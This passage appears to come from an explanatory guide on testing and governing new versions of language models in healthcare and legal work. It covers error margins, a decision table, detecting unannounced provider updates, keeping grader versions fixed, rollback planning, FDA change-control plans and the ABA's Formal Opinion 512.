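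Limiting B to routine questions, however, might not reduce the danger enough. In the 900 routine cases, B made five severe errors and A made four, but the interval for the difference extends to about 0.7 points, so B fails to meet the margin there too. It would be safer to use B to simplify the wording of leaflets that a pharmacist has already approved and will check again.

### What to do when the results conflict

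The table assumes that the organisation has set its limits in advance. "Within the margin" means that the whole interval lies below it.

| Result for the new version | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, and severe errors within the margin | Replace the old version in stages | Users gain, and the test has ruled out an unacceptable loss of safety |
| Preferred, but the whole interval is above the margin | Keep the old version | Clearer answers don't help a patient who misses urgent care |
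| Preferred, but the interval extends across the margin | Keep the old version, and test again on more cases if the benefit justifies the cost | The evidence doesn't settle whether the loss of safety is acceptable |
| Safer, but disliked | Find out what people dislike, fix it if possible, and test the amended version | People may ignore safe advice that they find confusing or unhelpful |
| Safer overall, but worse on one hazard | Keep the old version for that hazard, or send those cases to a person | A better average doesn't protect the people who have that problem |
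| No clear gain in safety or preference | Keep the old version unless the new one is cheaper or the old one is about to disappear | Any change can introduce faults that the test missed |
| Safer than the old version, but above the absolute limit | Use neither for this task | An improvement on a dangerous version can still be dangerous |

The invented example belongs in the third row. A larger test might show that B is acceptable, but the observed difference is twice the margin, so the money would probably be better spent on examining the 16 cases in which only B failed. If B failed most of them by leaving out warnings, the organisation could instruct it to check for urgent symptoms and legal deadlines before answering. B with that instruction would be a new version and would need testing on new cases, because the organisation designed the instruction around the old ones.

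The fourth row is the hardest to apply. Users may dislike B only until they get used to its style, or its answers may be too long for a busy nurse to use. A small change may solve the problem, as the added explanation did in Bangalore. If it doesn't, a test with real users can show whether B's safer advice still leads to safer decisions. If so, the organisation should adopt B, even if A remains more popular.

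Sometimes the best available model isn't good enough. In *Don't Mistake Advancements for Improvement*, Hron (2025), the chief technology officer of the legal software company Thomson Reuters, describes a comparison of leading models on long legal documents. Some lost track of earlier passages, and others gave plausible but unsound answers. The company delayed the release, changed how its software divided up the documents, and released the product only when it was satisfied with the answers. Hron gives no error rates, so customers can't tell how strict the standard was.

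### Updates that nobody announces

All of this assumes that the organisation knows when a new version arrives. Kaplan (2026) warns in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

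The best protection is a fixed version, which the provider identifies by a date or number and promises not to change. The organisation should also record everything else that shapes the answers, including its own instructions, the sources the model can search, and the reasoning setting. The reasoning setting can affect how a model behaves, as Kaplan found after training a small reasoning model on harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its measured behaviour hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. The result comes from one small model, but a hospital that turns down the reasoning setting to save money should treat the change as a new version.

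Repeat testing can reveal a change that the provider didn't announce. Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so the evaluator first has to compare the model with itself. Suppose version A changes its recommended action in 10 of 200 cases when the evaluator runs them twice on the same day. If 30 of the 200 recommendations differ a month later, chance is an unlikely explanation. Kaplan found that most of the noise in such tests came from the tested model rather than the model grader, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would.

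Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposal to run such a test every night. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells this kind of work, but the idea is inexpensive to adopt. A nightly test of 200 cases can't detect a rise in severe errors from 1% to 2%. It can only show that something has changed and that a full comparison is due. The evaluator should also check each type of question separately, since in Kaplan's experiments a single overall score would have hidden a shift that affected only some types.

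The model grader's version needs to stay fixed too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared different versions of graders within three model families. In all three, switching versions changed the rankings more than rerunning either version did. If the organisation grades A with last year's grader and B with this year's, it can mistake a change in the grader for a change in the model. When the grader changes, both versions should first mark the same answers, and the new one should then mark A and B afresh.

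### Keeping a way back

Before B goes live, the organisation should decide which events will make it return to A and who can order the return at any hour. The triggers could include a single confirmed severe injury linked to B or a set number of severe errors in a week's drafts. Staff also need to rehearse the switch, because a record of A's name won't be enough to restore the old system if somebody has since rewritten the instructions and software for B.

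The organisation should record which version produced each answer. Otherwise, it could restore the old version on Tuesday without knowing which of Monday's patients received advice from the new one. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider similar points, including criteria for restoring an earlier version, how to show users which version they are using, and how to track harm after each update.

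A hospital or law firm that rents its model can return to an old version only while the provider keeps it running. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o and other older models without warning, according to Hron, and made them available again within days. Customers can ask for a minimum notice period in their contracts and keep a second tested model in reserve. They also need a procedure for working without any model, so that they don't approve an untested version just to restore service.

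### What the FDA asks when a medical model changes

The manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device usually needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for certain changes in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The current FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks.

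The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its authorised plan. Under the 2024 text, a significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. In another version of the alarm example, the retrained software predicts instability before it begins. This is an improvement, but the manufacturer can't advertise it without a new application, because the plan didn't include methods for testing predictions.

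Such plans suit a company that retrains its own software. They are harder to write for a product built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer may not know what will change or when. The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) raises this problem. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options under consideration range from keeping internal records of a change to getting FDA authorisation before making it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device as well as the underlying model. The FDA also asks how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect a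 provider's updates.

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of the model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that current quality rules require rechecking when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative model's performance may drift without any distinct change. Lenz also notes that the FDA has been reluctant to trade certainty before approval for later monitoring. Monitoring is a weak substitute where the harm is rare and severe, because it may detect the problem only after several patients have been hurt.

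None of this is policy yet, since the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period ended on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

Many hospital tools fall outside these rules because not all health software counts as a medical device. Stanford Medicine reported in January 2026 that the FDA had signalled looser oversight of some software that supports clinical decisions, which leaves more of the checking to developers and health systems. A clinic whose nurses use B to draft replies may therefore find that nobody else has tested the new version for that purpose.

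### What lawyers owe their clients

Lawyers have no equivalent of a change control plan. In the United States, their main national guidance is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, which applies existing duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state's own rules bind its lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers should understand what their tools can and can't do, keep that understanding current as the tools change, and protect clients' confidential information. Supervising lawyers are also responsible for how their staff use the tools.

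The opinion does not prescribe a test for new versions, but under it, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and good experience with a tool can justify checking less. A lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to read every remaining contract in full. If the provider then replaces version A with version B, the earlier comparison does not show whether B is accurate, so the lawyer should test B on a new sample or go back to reading the contracts.
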